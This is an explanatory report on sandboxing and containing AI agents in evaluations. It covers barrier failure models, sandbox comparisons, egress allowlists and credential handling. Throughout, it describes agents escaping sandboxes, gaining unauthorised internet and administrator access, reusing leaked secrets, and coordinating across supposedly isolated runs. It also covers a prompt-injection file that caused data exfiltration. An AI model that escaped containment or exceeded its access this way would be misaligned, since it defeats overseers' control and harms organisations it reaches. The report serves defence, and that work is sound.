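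That is a fairly optimistic value. Rausand and Lundteigen report that the checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values from 0.5% to 5% for the units that process signals, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that carry out the safety action. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites data ranging from 7% to 40%. In that range, the imaginary laboratory could expect between 70 and 400 breaches in 100,000 runs. For shared failures to be as rare as the one in a million calculated for independent barriers, β would have to be about 0.01%. The published values come from industrial equipment and can't be applied directly to sandboxes, but they make a claim of one in a million hard to believe without strong evidence that the barriers share almost nothing.

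Littlewood also gives an example of how shared causes of failure mean that a designer needs more reliable components. A system works as long as at least two of its three components work, and it must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail 18 times in 1,000 and the system would still meet that target. With a realistic allowance for shared causes, each can fail only about 5 times in 1,000.

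This crude model assumes that a common-cause event defeats every component, when a real flaw might open two barriers and leave the third closed. It also treats β as fixed, so making each barrier ten times more reliable makes shared failures ten times rarer. Littlewood warns that this may be wrong, because improving the barriers might remove the faults peculiar to each one and leave the shared faults in place. He found little hard evidence on the question. The laboratory's chance of at least one breach in 100,000 runs is 63% if shared failures do become ten times rarer, and nearly 100% if they remain as frequent as before.

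### Hard runs and easy runs

Barriers can also fail together without sharing a flaw. Littlewood explains this with Hughes's model of emergency pumps. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail. In the extreme case, no pump will start under the conditions that occur 10% of the time, and every pump works otherwise. Two pumps then fail as often as one, so the second adds no protection.

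The same reasoning applies to test runs. Suppose that 98% of runs pose no threat to the barriers, while in the other 2% the agent has an even chance of defeating each one. Each barrier still fails in 1 run in 100 on average, and within any one run the barriers fail independently. But the chance that all three fail is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or 1 run in 400, which is 2,500 times the original estimate of 1 in a million.

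AI laboratories should expect the failure rates of their barriers to rise and fall together. A more capable model makes every barrier more likely to fail, and a task with no legitimate solution might do the same. Failure rates measured with last year's models, or averaged over easy and hard tasks, will therefore understate the danger in the runs where it is greatest.

### Why the barriers should differ

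Drouin uses pumps to distinguish redundancy, independence and diversity. Two pumps instead of one provide redundancy. Separate pipes and compartments make the pumps independent. If one has an electric motor and the other runs on steam, they are also diverse.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that the value of redundancy in security depends on the attack. They are answering an old objection that an attacker who can defeat one defence can defeat two copies of it. Their example is the 13 root servers that then supported the internet's naming system. An attacker who had to guess a separate password for each server would need about 13 times the effort. If one defect opened all the servers, the extra copies would add almost no work. A more subtle attacker might corrupt a single server in a way that misled the whole set, and extra servers would then only provide more places to start.

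Diversity reduces the risk that layers will share faults, but seldom removes it. Littlewood describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which many of 27 versions of a program had faults in common. Different programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Littlewood and Strigini therefore conclude that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct". They add that systems built from several versions were still much more reliable on average than a single version.

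Designers can take three increasingly demanding approaches to keeping barriers from failing together. The first is to keep the barriers apart, so that as few causes as possible affect more than one. The second is to force them to differ, for example by requiring different methods for the same job. The third, which requires knowing each barrier's weaknesses, is to choose a barrier that is strongest against whatever is most likely to get past the others.

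The benefit of that last approach appears in a formula for two monitors, each of which looks for attacks:

P(both miss) = Q₁ × Q₂ + cov(θ₁, θ₂).

Here Q₁ and Q₂ are the monitors' average miss rates, and θ₁ and θ₂ are their miss rates for a given attack. The covariance is positive when the monitors tend to miss the same attacks and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses.

Suppose that half of all attacks go through the network and half through files, and that monitors miss attacks independently within each kind. The first monitor misses 10% of network attacks and 50% of file attacks, an average of 30%. Adding a second monitor with the same miss rates would leave 13% of attacks undetected. A different second monitor misses 60% of network attacks but only 10% of file attacks. Its average is worse, at 35%, but pairing it with the first leaves only 5.5% undetected, which is also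 better than the 10.5% expected if their misses were independent across all attacks. A laboratory that bought the two monitors with the best average scores could therefore end up with the weaker pair, and it couldn't tell this from the averages alone.

Diversity also has drawbacks. A second monitor raises more false alarms and takes more computing time. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diverse equipment because the added complexity leads to maintenance mistakes, and they recommend simple designs partly because complicated ones can hide couplings. A few barriers that the staff understand are probably more useful than a long list that nobody can keep track of.

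### False depth

Barriers that look separate on a diagram can effectively be one if a single failure opens them all. The NSA recommends nested firewalls, with one at the edge of the network and a stricter one inside. If staff manage both from the same administrator account, anyone who steals that account can open both. Buying the firewalls from different manufacturers protects against a flaw in one product, but not against a stolen account.

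An agent that gains full control of a machine may be able to switch off a monitor running on it or alter the monitor's records, so the monitor can fail when the laboratory most needs it. The laboratory can instead send the records to a separate machine, using a credential that permits adding entries but not changing them. A monitor outside the watched machine can also treat missing records as a warning, because they may mean that something has gone wrong at the source.

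Other shared weaknesses are harder to spot. Littlewood and Strigini mention two encryption methods that use the same key. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) describes how ordinary containers, a common kind of sandbox, can share a weakness through the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. Human checks can share weaknesses too. Two engineers who review a configuration against the same incomplete checklist will probably overlook the same thing.

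Staff can use the list of coupling factors to look for false depth. For each barrier, they can write down the account that controls it, the machine and software it runs on, who maintains it and what it needs to work. Any entry that appears more than once deserves attention. If the same account controls every barrier, containment depends on that account, however many barriers there are.

### An agent that keeps trying

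The calculations so far treat a run as one trial, but an agent can make many attempts in a single run. If a barrier fails on 1 attempt in 100, and the agent makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If the agent could make 100 such attempts at each of three barriers in turn, it would get through all three in about a quarter of its runs.

This is too pessimistic in one respect, because an attempt that has failed will usually fail again if the agent repeats it exactly against the same software. The agent gains only if it varies its approach. But once an attempt succeeds, the same regularity helps the agent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program that fails under particular conditions will fail every time those conditions recur until someone corrects the fault. They also expect the pattern of intrusions to change after intruders discover a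 hole, because they may use it intensively. A defence that failed 1 time in 100 can then fail almost every time.

The danger grows if one run can pass its findings to the next. Suppose there are three barriers, each run has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past the next unbroken one, and later runs can use what earlier runs found. Each barrier lasts about 100 runs on average, so the agents get past all three after about 300. If every run had to start from nothing, it would take a million runs on average.

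OpenAI's incident was closer to the shared case. When agents gained unauthorised internet access in May, they relied partly on information that other agents had left in the package service. On July 19, agents running a different model recovered secrets left there by earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI concluded that agents can persist across tasks and build on one another's progress, which is one reason it wants controls that are independent of each other.

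A laboratory can make its runs more like separate trials by giving each one a fresh sandbox and its own credentials, and by clearing anything a run leaves in a shared service. Clearing up won't be enough if training has already taught the model what earlier runs discovered. Detection also helps more than the single-trial calculation implies. In the 300-run example, about 200 runs pass between the failure of the first barrier and that of the last. If someone notices the first failure, stops the series and repairs the barrier, the agents have to start again. If someone only logs the alert, later runs have to get through only the remaining barriers.

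### How the two practices fit together

Zero trust reduces what an agent can reach from any one point, while defence in depth limits the damage a single failure can do. In the imaginary laboratory, an agent that captured the package proxy could contact four parts without zero trust, but only the internet gateway with it. Defence in depth adds an alert or an automatic shutdown if the proxy tries to reach anything other than the approved package collections.

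Defence in depth without zero trust leaves a different gap, because three excellent outer barriers can still enclose an implicit trust zone. Zero trust also makes defence in depth easier to manage, because the laboratory needs no second barrier behind a connection it has closed.

The practices can conflict at the policy engine. One engine makes the decisions for all four of the imaginary laboratory's enforcement points, so they are not fully independent layers. Reliability engineers would call the engine a coupling factor. If a bad rule caused it to approve everything in 1 run in 10,000, the laboratory would have the same shared flaw as in the worked example, however many enforcement points it had.

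A second copy of the engine would apply the same bad rule, although it would keep the service available if the first copy crashed. The laboratory is better protected if it keeps some barriers that the engine cannot open, such as the missing network path from the sandbox to the cluster manager. The gateway can also hold its own short list of permitted destinations, which staff change from a separate account, so that traffic leaves only when both the list and the engine allow it. Staff must then approve every new package collection in two places, and the second approval adds protection only if the person giving it checks the request independently.

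## Separating the agent's code from the host machine

The policy engine does not control the barrier between the agent's code and the host, the computer that runs the sandbox. In the imaginary laboratory, a single host may run dozens of sandboxes. An agent that escaped from its sandbox onto the host could read the other runs' files and present their certificates as its own.

The mechanisms that separate code from the host differ mainly in how much of the host the code still uses. The most important shared part is usually the operating system's kernel. To open a file or send data, a program must send the kernel a request called a system call. If the kernel mishandles a system call, the program may gain unintended powers.

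### Restrictions on a single program

The lightest mechanism runs the agent's code as an ordinary program on the host but has the kernel refuse some of its requests. Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS limit which files a program may open, which system calls it may make and whether it may use the network. *What every dev should know about AI sandboxes* (Engineer's Codex) describes them as very fast, with no overhead, and says that Anthropic uses this approach for the command-line version of its coding agent, Claude Code. Users don't have to install container software.

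The agent's code still shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could expose the whole host. It also shares everything else on the machine that the rules don't cover, so a forgotten rule could expose whatever it should have protected.

The rules also need to be enforced where the agent can't interfere with them. Pirch and colleagues examined four agent systems that run on a user's computer and found that all four enforced their file rules at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. An attacker who took over that code would be well placed to bypass the rules.

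### Containers

A container gives the agent's code its own files and its own view of running programs and network connections, but the code still uses the host's kernel. A flaw in that kernel, a flaw in the runtime (the software that sets up the container), or careless settings can expose the host and every other container on it. Singh and colleagues note that a container's security also depends on how the host is configured and where the container's starting files came from.

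Containers are popular because they start quickly and use few resources. Tools in Data Science's *Sandboxing Agent Code* (2026) recommends them for ordinary data processing and software builds whose results are disposable. Containers are much less suitable for an agent with hacking skills. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in each of 18 tasks built around containers with known weaknesses.

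The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose advice Marchand and colleagues cite, considers a virtual machine the bare minimum for separation. It recommends putting a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and other privileges the code doesn't need.

### Containers with an intermediate kernel

gVisor, a Google project, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This intermediate kernel is itself a program. It handles most of the container's system calls and passes relatively little on to the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that gVisor could make only 84 different system calls to the host, while an ordinary container in their tests could make more than 400.

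An intermediate kernel, a program that runs between the agent's code and the host's kernel, makes flaws in the host's kernel much harder for that code to reach. A flaw in the intermediate kernel might give an attacker control of it, but it runs under tight restrictions, so the attacker would probably need a second flaw to take over the host.

gVisor's main drawback is compatibility. It doesn't reproduce every feature of Linux, so programs that depend on a missing feature will fail or need changes. Programs that make many system calls may also run more slowly, because each call goes through more steps. A laboratory should therefore check that its tasks can be solved inside gVisor before running an evaluation there.

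### Virtual machines and micro virtual machines

A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel, called the guest kernel. A hypervisor divides the physical processor and memory among the virtual machines, and supporting software imitates devices such as disks and network cards. The agent can take over the guest kernel and still be confined to its virtual machine. However, the agent shares the hypervisor, the imitated devices and the physical processor with the host, and a flaw in any of them could expose the host.

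Virtual machines start more slowly than containers and take more work to operate. A micro virtual machine leaves out most of the emulated devices, so it starts faster and has fewer places where flaws could occur. But it needs access to the processor's virtualisation features, and Engineer's Codex points out that this access isn't available everywhere.

The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* describes a product that puts a coding agent in a micro virtual machine with its own container software. The agent can build and run containers there without access to the software that manages containers on the host. It can use the project's files and whatever network access the rules allow, but it cannot see the host's other files or running programs. If the user signs in to Claude from inside the sandbox, the session credential stays on the host.

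Recent evidence suggests that an ordinary virtual machine is not enough to contain the most capable agents. The security company Trail of Bits asked GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from the kind of virtual machine one of its researchers normally used as a sandbox. According to the company's *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), the model escaped three times, even though the researcher updated the software after each of the first two escapes. Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) highlights the conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine gives an agent too much to attack, since even innocuous features such as a display add targets.

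This was one model attacking one set-up on a developer's own computer, and a stripped-down micro virtual machine would have exposed less for it to attack. Virtual machines are still useful because they remove the shared kernel, and OpenAI is moving to virtual-machine sandboxes as part of the response to its own incident. But the result does mean that a laboratory testing such a model should plan for the virtual machine to fail.

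### Five products compared

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products. Daytona uses ordinary containers, gVisor uses its intermediate kernel, and e2b, microsandbox and Arrakis use micro virtual machines. They distinguished each product from its engine, the underlying software that does the isolating, because a product can weaken a good engine through its settings or by running an old version. They ran all the products on the same physical server with default settings. They assumed a threat from AISI's grading scheme, in which an organisation runs untrusted code on its own machines.

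| Product and engine | Kernel features reachable (of 14) | Host details leaked (of 28) | Protections blocked (of 6) | Published flaws in two years | Engine version in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona (runc) | 11 | 10 | 5 | 4 | Current |
| gVisor (runsc) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Current |
| e2b (Firecracker) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Unchanged for 399 days |
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | 12 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Unchanged for 471 days |
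| microsandbox (libkrun) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Current |

A system's **attack surface** is everything an attacker can send input to. Andronchik and Lokhmakov first counted the different system calls each engine made to the host while its sandbox ran a fixed data-processing job. The counts ranged from 8 for Arrakis to 62 for Daytona. They then tested from inside each sandbox whether 14 kernel features associated with past attacks would respond. Arrakis did worst on this test, despite having made the fewest different system calls.

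A kernel's response doesn't mean that an attack would work, and the risk may also depend on whose kernel responded. Daytona and microsandbox both have 11 reachable features, but they aren't necessarily equally dangerous, because code in Daytona interacts directly with the host's kernel, while code in microsandbox has a guest kernel in between.

The 28 leakage tests checked for details that identify the host, such as its processor model, total memory or disk serial numbers. An attacker can use some of these details to work out which security fixes the host has. Most of Daytona's ten leaks come directly from sharing a kernel. Arrakis's only leak comes from a default setting that the operator can change.

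Andronchik and Lokhmakov also examined whether an operator could add standard Linux protections without rewriting each product. They considered seven, but the test server did not support one. The three products that use micro virtual machines allowed the other six. Daytona blocked five, four of them because of a single choice about how it starts containers, although its engine, runc, would have accepted those four. For most of the protections that weren't already active, they judged from the source code that an operator could add them, without testing whether the sandbox would still work afterwards.

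The five engines had 11 published flaws between them in the two years to May 2026, while the Linux kernel had about 3,500. That difference is a strong argument against sharing the host's kernel. Code in an ordinary container can try to exploit any flaw in the host's kernel that an unprivileged program can trigger. In a micro virtual machine, the same flaw would normally affect only the guest kernel.

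Small numbers of engine flaws are harder to interpret. All four of runc's flaws could help code escape to the host to some degree, and none of gVisor's could. Firecracker had the tightest filter on system calls of any engine tested, yet both of its flaws could help code escape, because they were in parts of the software that the filter has to leave usable. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published flaws in libkrun, but that may only mean that few people have looked. They also found no academic study of it and no public fuzzing, which is automated testing with large numbers of unusual inputs.

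gVisor was the only one of the five engines with continuous public fuzzing. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written 18 fuzz tests, but their automatic checks only confirmed that the tests could be built and never ran them. An outside auditor later found a serious flaw by hand in a component that one of those tests covered.

**Patching.** The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor almost always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw. gVisor's developers released fixes for its more recent flaws 165 to 458 days before the flaws became public. Whether users received the fixes depended mainly on the product they used. Arrakis had kept the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days and missed 12 releases. Two of the security fixes it missed were for serious flaws. Daytona, which had the weakest isolation, was up to date.

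A laboratory that chose a sandbox by its mechanism alone could therefore install a well-designed sandbox whose engine has publicly known vulnerabilities. It can avoid this by checking the engine's version and updating it when a fix comes out, at least if it runs the product on its own machines. Customers of e2b's cloud version couldn't see which engine version they were using.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov don't rank the products overall, because an operator who mainly fears escapes has different needs from one who mainly fears slow patching. Their four standards cover resistance to escapes, leakage, added protections and patching. No product met all four, and only gVisor fully met the standard for resisting escapes. They didn't try to break out of any product or measure its control of network egress, so the results compare the conditions for an escape rather than the chance of one.

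### Hardware-protected environments

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor and its firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) keep the virtual machine's memory private even from the host's operating system and hypervisor. This protects the virtual machine from the host, which is the reverse of containment. Putting only the agent in such a machine would mainly hide it from the host and make it harder to monitor.

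Confidential virtual machines become useful for containment when they protect the software that supervises the agent. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from Imperial College London and Microsoft, proposes giving every agent two of them. One runs the agent and its tools, and the other checks everything the agent sends or stores.

The agent's machine has only two working connections, one for network traffic and one for files, and both lead to the Airlock machine. The firmware prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with anything else. Neither the agent's machine nor the host can change this arrangement while the system is running.

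When the agent tries to open a web connection, a small program beside it forwards the request to a supervisor on the Airlock machine. The supervisor checks the destination against a list supplied by the user. Before the supervisor opens a new encrypted web connection, the system writes a record to a ledger on an outside service, where entries can be added but not altered. The agent holds dummy credentials, and the supervisor substitutes the real ones in requests to approved destinations. File requests go through a similar check, because the Airlock machine stores the agent's files.

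Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent has already escaped its sandbox and taken over the kernel of its virtual machine. It would still have to send every request through the Airlock machine. If it also took over the Airlock machine, the access rules and credentials would no longer be safe, but the records already in the ledger would survive. The agent could erase only the last few seconds of activity that the system records asynchronously, such as file access.

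The main costs are a loss of less than 15% in file-system performance and in latency for small messages, and the loss of half or more of network bandwidth. The detailed measurements vary:

| Operation | Change with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Ordinary file reads and writes | At most 14% slower |
| Small writes that must reach the disk before the program continues | 35% lower throughput, 2.5 times the delay |
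| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 12% faster |
| Round trip for a 256-kilobyte message | 118% slower |
| Network throughput between the agent and the supervisor | 51–70% lower |
| Complete agent tasks | 7% slower |

The last row comes from 12 tasks, each run six times with and without Airlock. The average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Most of that time went on waiting for the language model, which Airlock doesn't slow down. Turning on the ledger raised the average to 95 seconds, mainly because each new web connection waited about a quarter of a second for its record. An evaluation that downloads many large packages would probably slow down more than these tasks did.

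No commercial processor with the necessary Arm features was available, so the team measured the system's speed on a development board that imitates those features in software. They expect lower overhead on real hardware. They base their case for the system's security on an analysis of its design and report no trial against a capable agent.

Airlock's two machines share a processor and firmware, and a flaw in either could defeat the separation between them. The machines can also affect each other's timing in ways that might carry information. In the prototype, both run the same version of Linux, so a single flaw could affect both, although the agent can reach the supervisor's copy only through the two controlled connections. Using a different operating system for the supervisor would reduce this risk but would mean more software to maintain.

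### Fitting the sandbox to the evaluation

In August 2025, AISI published guidance on choosing a sandbox, along with three add-ons for its Inspect software. The first uses Docker Compose, a tool for running groups of containers, and is an easy way to start. The second uses Kubernetes, which can simulate more complex environments and start or stop containers as demand changes. The third uses Proxmox to provide virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

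AISI mainly advises matching the sandbox to the evaluation. A more capable model or a higher-stakes test needs stronger isolation, and the senior person responsible for the risk should decide each case with the technical leads. AISI kept this principle in its *Engineering Playbook* in June 2026.

When the guidance came out, AISI's main concern was that agents might damage infrastructure by accident. It was already running tests of deliberate escape and researching defences against models that might attack their sandboxes. It also identified a risk that a future agent might use the exchange of commands and results to attack Inspect, the controlling program outside the sandbox. A strong virtual machine might not prevent this, because the laboratory has chosen to allow that connection.

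In the imaginary laboratory, an agent that draws a chart from a supplied table could reasonably work in a well-configured container. Tools in Data Science similarly distinguishes code that transforms a supplied file from code that installs packages or can reach credentials and an internal network. A hacking evaluation needs at least a virtual machine with a container inside it. Given the Trail of Bits result, it would also be sensible to run each such evaluation on its own host, keep valuable credentials off that host, and wipe it afterwards. An agent that escaped would then gain very little. Separate hosts require more machines and more waiting, so it makes sense to reserve them for the runs where an escape is most likely.

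These mechanisms protect the host, but they don't make a permitted service safe. Abdollahi and colleagues explicitly exclude the misuse of authorised remote services from Airlock's guarantees. If the rules let an agent contact the package proxy, Airlock will deliver the agent's requests, and the agent could still reach the internet through the proxy while its own sandbox remained intact.

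## Network paths, shared services and credentials

When a laboratory says a sandbox has no internet access, it is claiming that every route out is closed, including routes through other machines. Removing the sandbox's own internet connection closes only the direct route. The agents in the July incident had no direct internet access, and OpenAI concluded that this restriction is not enough when agents can also reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private links between networks, any of which may provide a transitive path to the internet.

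*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) treats the test environment as part of the security boundary and recommends that testers list an agent's tools, credentials and egress paths before the run starts.

### Mapping the paths

To find the transitive paths, a defender lists the services the sandbox may contact, then whatever each of those may contact, and continues until nothing new appears. In the imaginary laboratory, the sandbox may contact two services directly.

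| Direct connection | What lies beyond it | What should limit the path |
|---|---|---|
| Package proxy | The internet gateway, then the public internet | The proxy fetches only approved packages |
| Package proxy | Other runs that use the same stored copies | No run can leave anything there for another |
| Results store | Other runs' files, and the staff computers that open them | Each run can only read its own task and add its own answer |

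The sandbox's own rules list two destinations, but data can reach four through the permitted connections: the proxy, the store, the gateway and the internet. The cluster manager is not one of them, because no other part may open a connection to it. But it opens connections to the sandbox and reads the replies, so a complete map also has to show where data travels after a connection opens. The results store is easy to overlook for the same reason, because it never opens a connection, but staff read its files on computers that probably have internet access.

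The package proxy is the most serious entry because it has a permission that the sandbox lacks. Security engineers call a system a "confused deputy" if someone with fewer privileges can get it to use its own on their behalf. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that AI agents with broad permissions can become confused deputies. In the laboratory, the agent is instead the less privileged user, and the proxy is the deputy.

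METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a testing platform called Hawk. According to the platform's documentation, *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a Hawk sandbox can by default reach only the other containers in its own run and the cluster's name-lookup service, which translates names into network addresses. Hawk also blocks the services from which a machine in Amazon's cloud can obtain its own credentials. Without that block, an agent might acquire the privileges of the machine it runs on.

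Some model providers offer tools, such as web search, that run on the provider's servers, where the sandbox's network rules have no effect. METR's *Isolation Levels* therefore advises testers to treat switching on such a tool as granting network access. Operators can make Hawk reject requests for these tools. The rejection message doesn't name the setting that would allow them, because the model under test may have made the request.

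### Default-deny egress and allowlists

Under default-deny egress, the network refuses every outgoing connection except those to destinations on an allowlist. The alternative is to permit everything except a list of forbidden destinations, which requires staff to think of every dangerous one in advance. If they forget one, the path stays open and probably nobody notices, whereas forgetting an allowlist entry breaks a task and somebody looks into it.

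The protection an allowlist gives also depends on who writes it. At Hawk's "standard" level, each task's configuration determines what its sandbox may reach. At the "strict" level, the person who sets up the evaluation decides, and Hawk will not start a task configured for internet access when the evaluation grants none. This division is sensible because an evaluation may combine tasks from many authors, and one careless line in a task file could otherwise open a connection without the knowledge of the person running the evaluation.

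An allowlist can also differ between sandboxes. In an example from Kubernetes, two teams' sandboxes have different labels, and both are limited to name lookups, except that one team's sandboxes can also connect to the code-hosting site GitHub.

Precise lists take work to write. Hawk's strict level accepts only exact host names, and a download from Hugging Face needs two hosts besides the obvious one. If the tester leaves out a host, Hawk raises no error, and the omission shows up only when connections fail during the run. Lists also go out of date, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that incomplete or outdated lists may let agents reach resources beyond their intended privileges.

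Even an accurate allowlist may permit more than its author intended. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine with an allowlist of network destinations. The list included Anthropic's API because the product can't work without it. An outside party showed that a malicious file in a user's folder could make Claude upload other files from that folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy that enforced the list let the files through because their destination was on it, and didn't check whose account was receiving them.

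Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token. The company now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because allowing access to a site also allows everything a visitor can do there.

A proxy can narrow an agent's network access by restricting the kind of request as well as the destination. For sites on a strict allowlist, Hawk's usual proxy accepts only read requests, with an exception that lets an agent copy code from three code-hosting sites but not upload any. METR notes that even a read request can carry data out, and that the proxy cannot control what the site does in response. An allowlist is therefore strongest when it is short and the sites on it offer few functions.

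### Dividing the internal network

Micro-segmentation applies the same default to traffic inside the laboratory as egress rules apply to traffic leaving it. Forty sandboxes that are all allowed to contact one another have 40 × 39 = 1,560 possible connections between them, and an ordinary task in the laboratory needs none of these.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre illustrates the danger with a hypothetical customer support agent. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the organisation had connected to the agent without reviewing its privileges. Because the network around the agent is poorly segmented, the attacker moves on to the billing and refund agents.

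In Hawk, giving a task internet access doesn't give it access to anything inside the cluster. Hawk keeps runs apart with rules that limit what each sandbox may contact. METR cautions testers not to assume that anything else protects a machine in the cluster from a sandbox whose rules are wrong. A laboratory could add a second check at the receiving end, so that one faulty rule isn't enough to open the connection.

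Segmentation protects only the networks a laboratory controls. Anthropic ran the evaluations involved in its three incidents on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. This separation limited the danger to Anthropic, but it could not protect the outside organisations that the models reached through an open path to the internet.

### A live package proxy or a fixed copy

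The most common reason to give a sandbox a transitive path to the internet is to let it obtain software packages. OpenAI's internal package services were meant to limit direct contact with the outside and to make its research systems more reliable. Such a service can fetch packages from the internet on request or offer a fixed set of copies that staff assembled beforehand.

| | Live proxy | Fixed offline copy |
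|---|---|---|
| How packages arrive | The proxy fetches them when a run asks | Staff collect them, with everything they depend on, before the evaluation |
| What an agent can install | Anything in the approved collections | Only what staff foresaw |
| Main cost | Securing and monitoring a connected service during every run | Preparation, storage, and tasks that fail because a package is missing |
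| Path to the internet | Yes, through the proxy | None, if the server has no outgoing connection |
| Main remaining risk | A flaw in the proxy may lead outside | A flaw in the server may expose that server and the runs that use it |

A live proxy suits open-ended programming tasks, where nobody can list the necessary packages in advance. But the agent controls when the proxy contacts the internet and, within limits, what the proxy requests, so every proxy function that handles the agent's requests is part of the barrier. Package servers usually have many functions that a sandbox doesn't need, such as accepting uploads and managing accounts, and the laboratory has to disable these or block the sandbox from accessing them.

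The same flaw in the server would matter much less with a fixed copy, because an agent that took over the server would find no outgoing connection there. A fixed copy also gives every run the same versions, which makes scores easier to compare. Staff can check the packages for malicious code once, before any agent uses them, but an old copy may contain flaws that newer versions have fixed.

The main argument against a fixed copy is that it will sometimes lack a package, which can lower the score and may also change how the agent behaves. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the models in the July incident, it found that they probed their surroundings more when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. A badly prepared copy could therefore encourage the behaviour it is supposed to contain. The laboratory can reduce this risk by solving each task with the copy before the evaluation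 and by recording failed installations, so that staff can add missing packages before the next runs.

OpenAI's plan bars high-risk workloads from direct and transitive internet access, except for a service that supplies stored web content for specific purposes. Other research workloads may use that service to fetch live content only if OpenAI approves their case. For a hacking evaluation with a known set of tasks, a fixed copy seems the better choice, because the work of preparing it is small compared with the harm an escape could do. A live proxy is easier to justify when the agent has no reason to attack anything and the packages it will need are hard to predict.

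### What a leaked credential opens

A network rule determines which service a sandbox can contact, and a credential determines what it can do there. Suppose the imaginary laboratory is running forty sandboxes, and the agent in run 412 leaves its credential in a file that another run can read. How much harm this can do depends on how the laboratory issued the credential. In the table, each row keeps the protections from the row above and adds one.

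| What the laboratory issues | What the leaked credential opens | What investigators can tell |
|---|---|---|
| One credential for all runs, with full rights and no expiry | Every run's task and answer, and uploads to the package proxy, in this evaluation and later ones | Some run used it |
| A separate credential for each run | The same | Someone used run 412's credential |
| Rights limited to the run's own task and answer, and to downloads from the proxy | Run 412's task files, approved downloads, and adding to run 412's answer | As above, and attempts to do more appear as refusals |
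| Expiry at the end of the run | The same, but only until the run ends | As above, and later attempts appear as uses of an expired credential |
| Revocation on demand | Nothing, once staff cancel it | As above, and attempts after cancellation stand out |

Giving every run the same credential is convenient because staff can build it into the standard sandbox once. OpenAI gave many research workloads the same credential for its package service, and stopped giving it to new ones in early July after agents had compromised the service. Cancelling a shared credential stops every run that uses it, so staff have a reason to wait until they are certain that something is wrong.

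Giving each run its own credential makes activity easier to trace, but it doesn't narrow access unless the credential's rights are different too. The log also identifies only the run that a credential belongs to, even if another run used it. If run 430 found the file containing run 412's credential and used it, the log would attribute those requests to run 412. The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly warns that impostors acting under a trusted identity produce records that look legitimate. The laboratory can reduce the ambiguity by accepting each credential only from its own sandbox and by recording where each request came from.

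Leaked credentials do less harm if they allow the holder to download packages but not upload them, and to add an answer but not read or replace existing ones. These limits apply from the start of the run, whether or not anybody notices the leak.

**Expiry and revocation.** If a run lasts six hours and its credential lasts 90 days, a copy of the credential remains usable for months after the sandbox has gone. A shorter expiry closes that gap without anyone having to act. Revocation can cancel a credential before it expires, but someone must first notice the problem, and every service must then honour the cancellation. A service that checks permissions once and remembers the result may go on accepting a cancelled credential. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes this as an attacker exploiting a stale "allow" decision. The remedy is to check permissions at each use, as zero trust recommends.

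A stronger measure is to keep the valuable credential out of the sandbox. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that ran the agent's code in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to persuade the model to read its own environment. Anthropic observes that the obvious fix, narrowing the credentials' rights, relies on an assumption about what a model can't do with a limited credential, and that this assumption becomes less safe as models improve. Its newer design stores the credentials for outside services in a vault. When the agent calls a tool, a proxy uses a token for that session to fetch the right credential and makes the call itself.

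CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes a similar arrangement for testing agents that carry out attacks. A proxy adds credentials to requests after the requests leave the sandboxed program, and these credentials are either valid only for testing or decoys. In Hawk, the trusted program that calls the model holds a short-lived token, and the sandbox has no key to the model.

An agent that cannot read a credential can't leak it into a shared file or keep it after the run. But the agent can still use the credential indirectly by asking the proxy that holds it to act. If the proxy will delete a file on request, hiding the password from the agent does little to protect that file. The proxy therefore needs the same narrow permissions that a good per-run credential would have.

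### Keeping runs apart

Runs need to be isolated from each other as well as from the world outside the sandbox, though laboratories tend to think of isolation in terms of the outside world. Copying between runs distorts measurement, because if run 430 copies its answer from run 412, the laboratory counts two successes when it has observed only one. Runs that share what they learn can also get past a series of barriers much sooner.

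Two runs can communicate through any place where one can make a lasting change that the other can notice. Shared folders and message services are obvious examples, but a software cache, a log that runs can read or a list of recent downloads may work too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, all meant to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the shared package service, which apparently was not designed to keep its users' activity separate.

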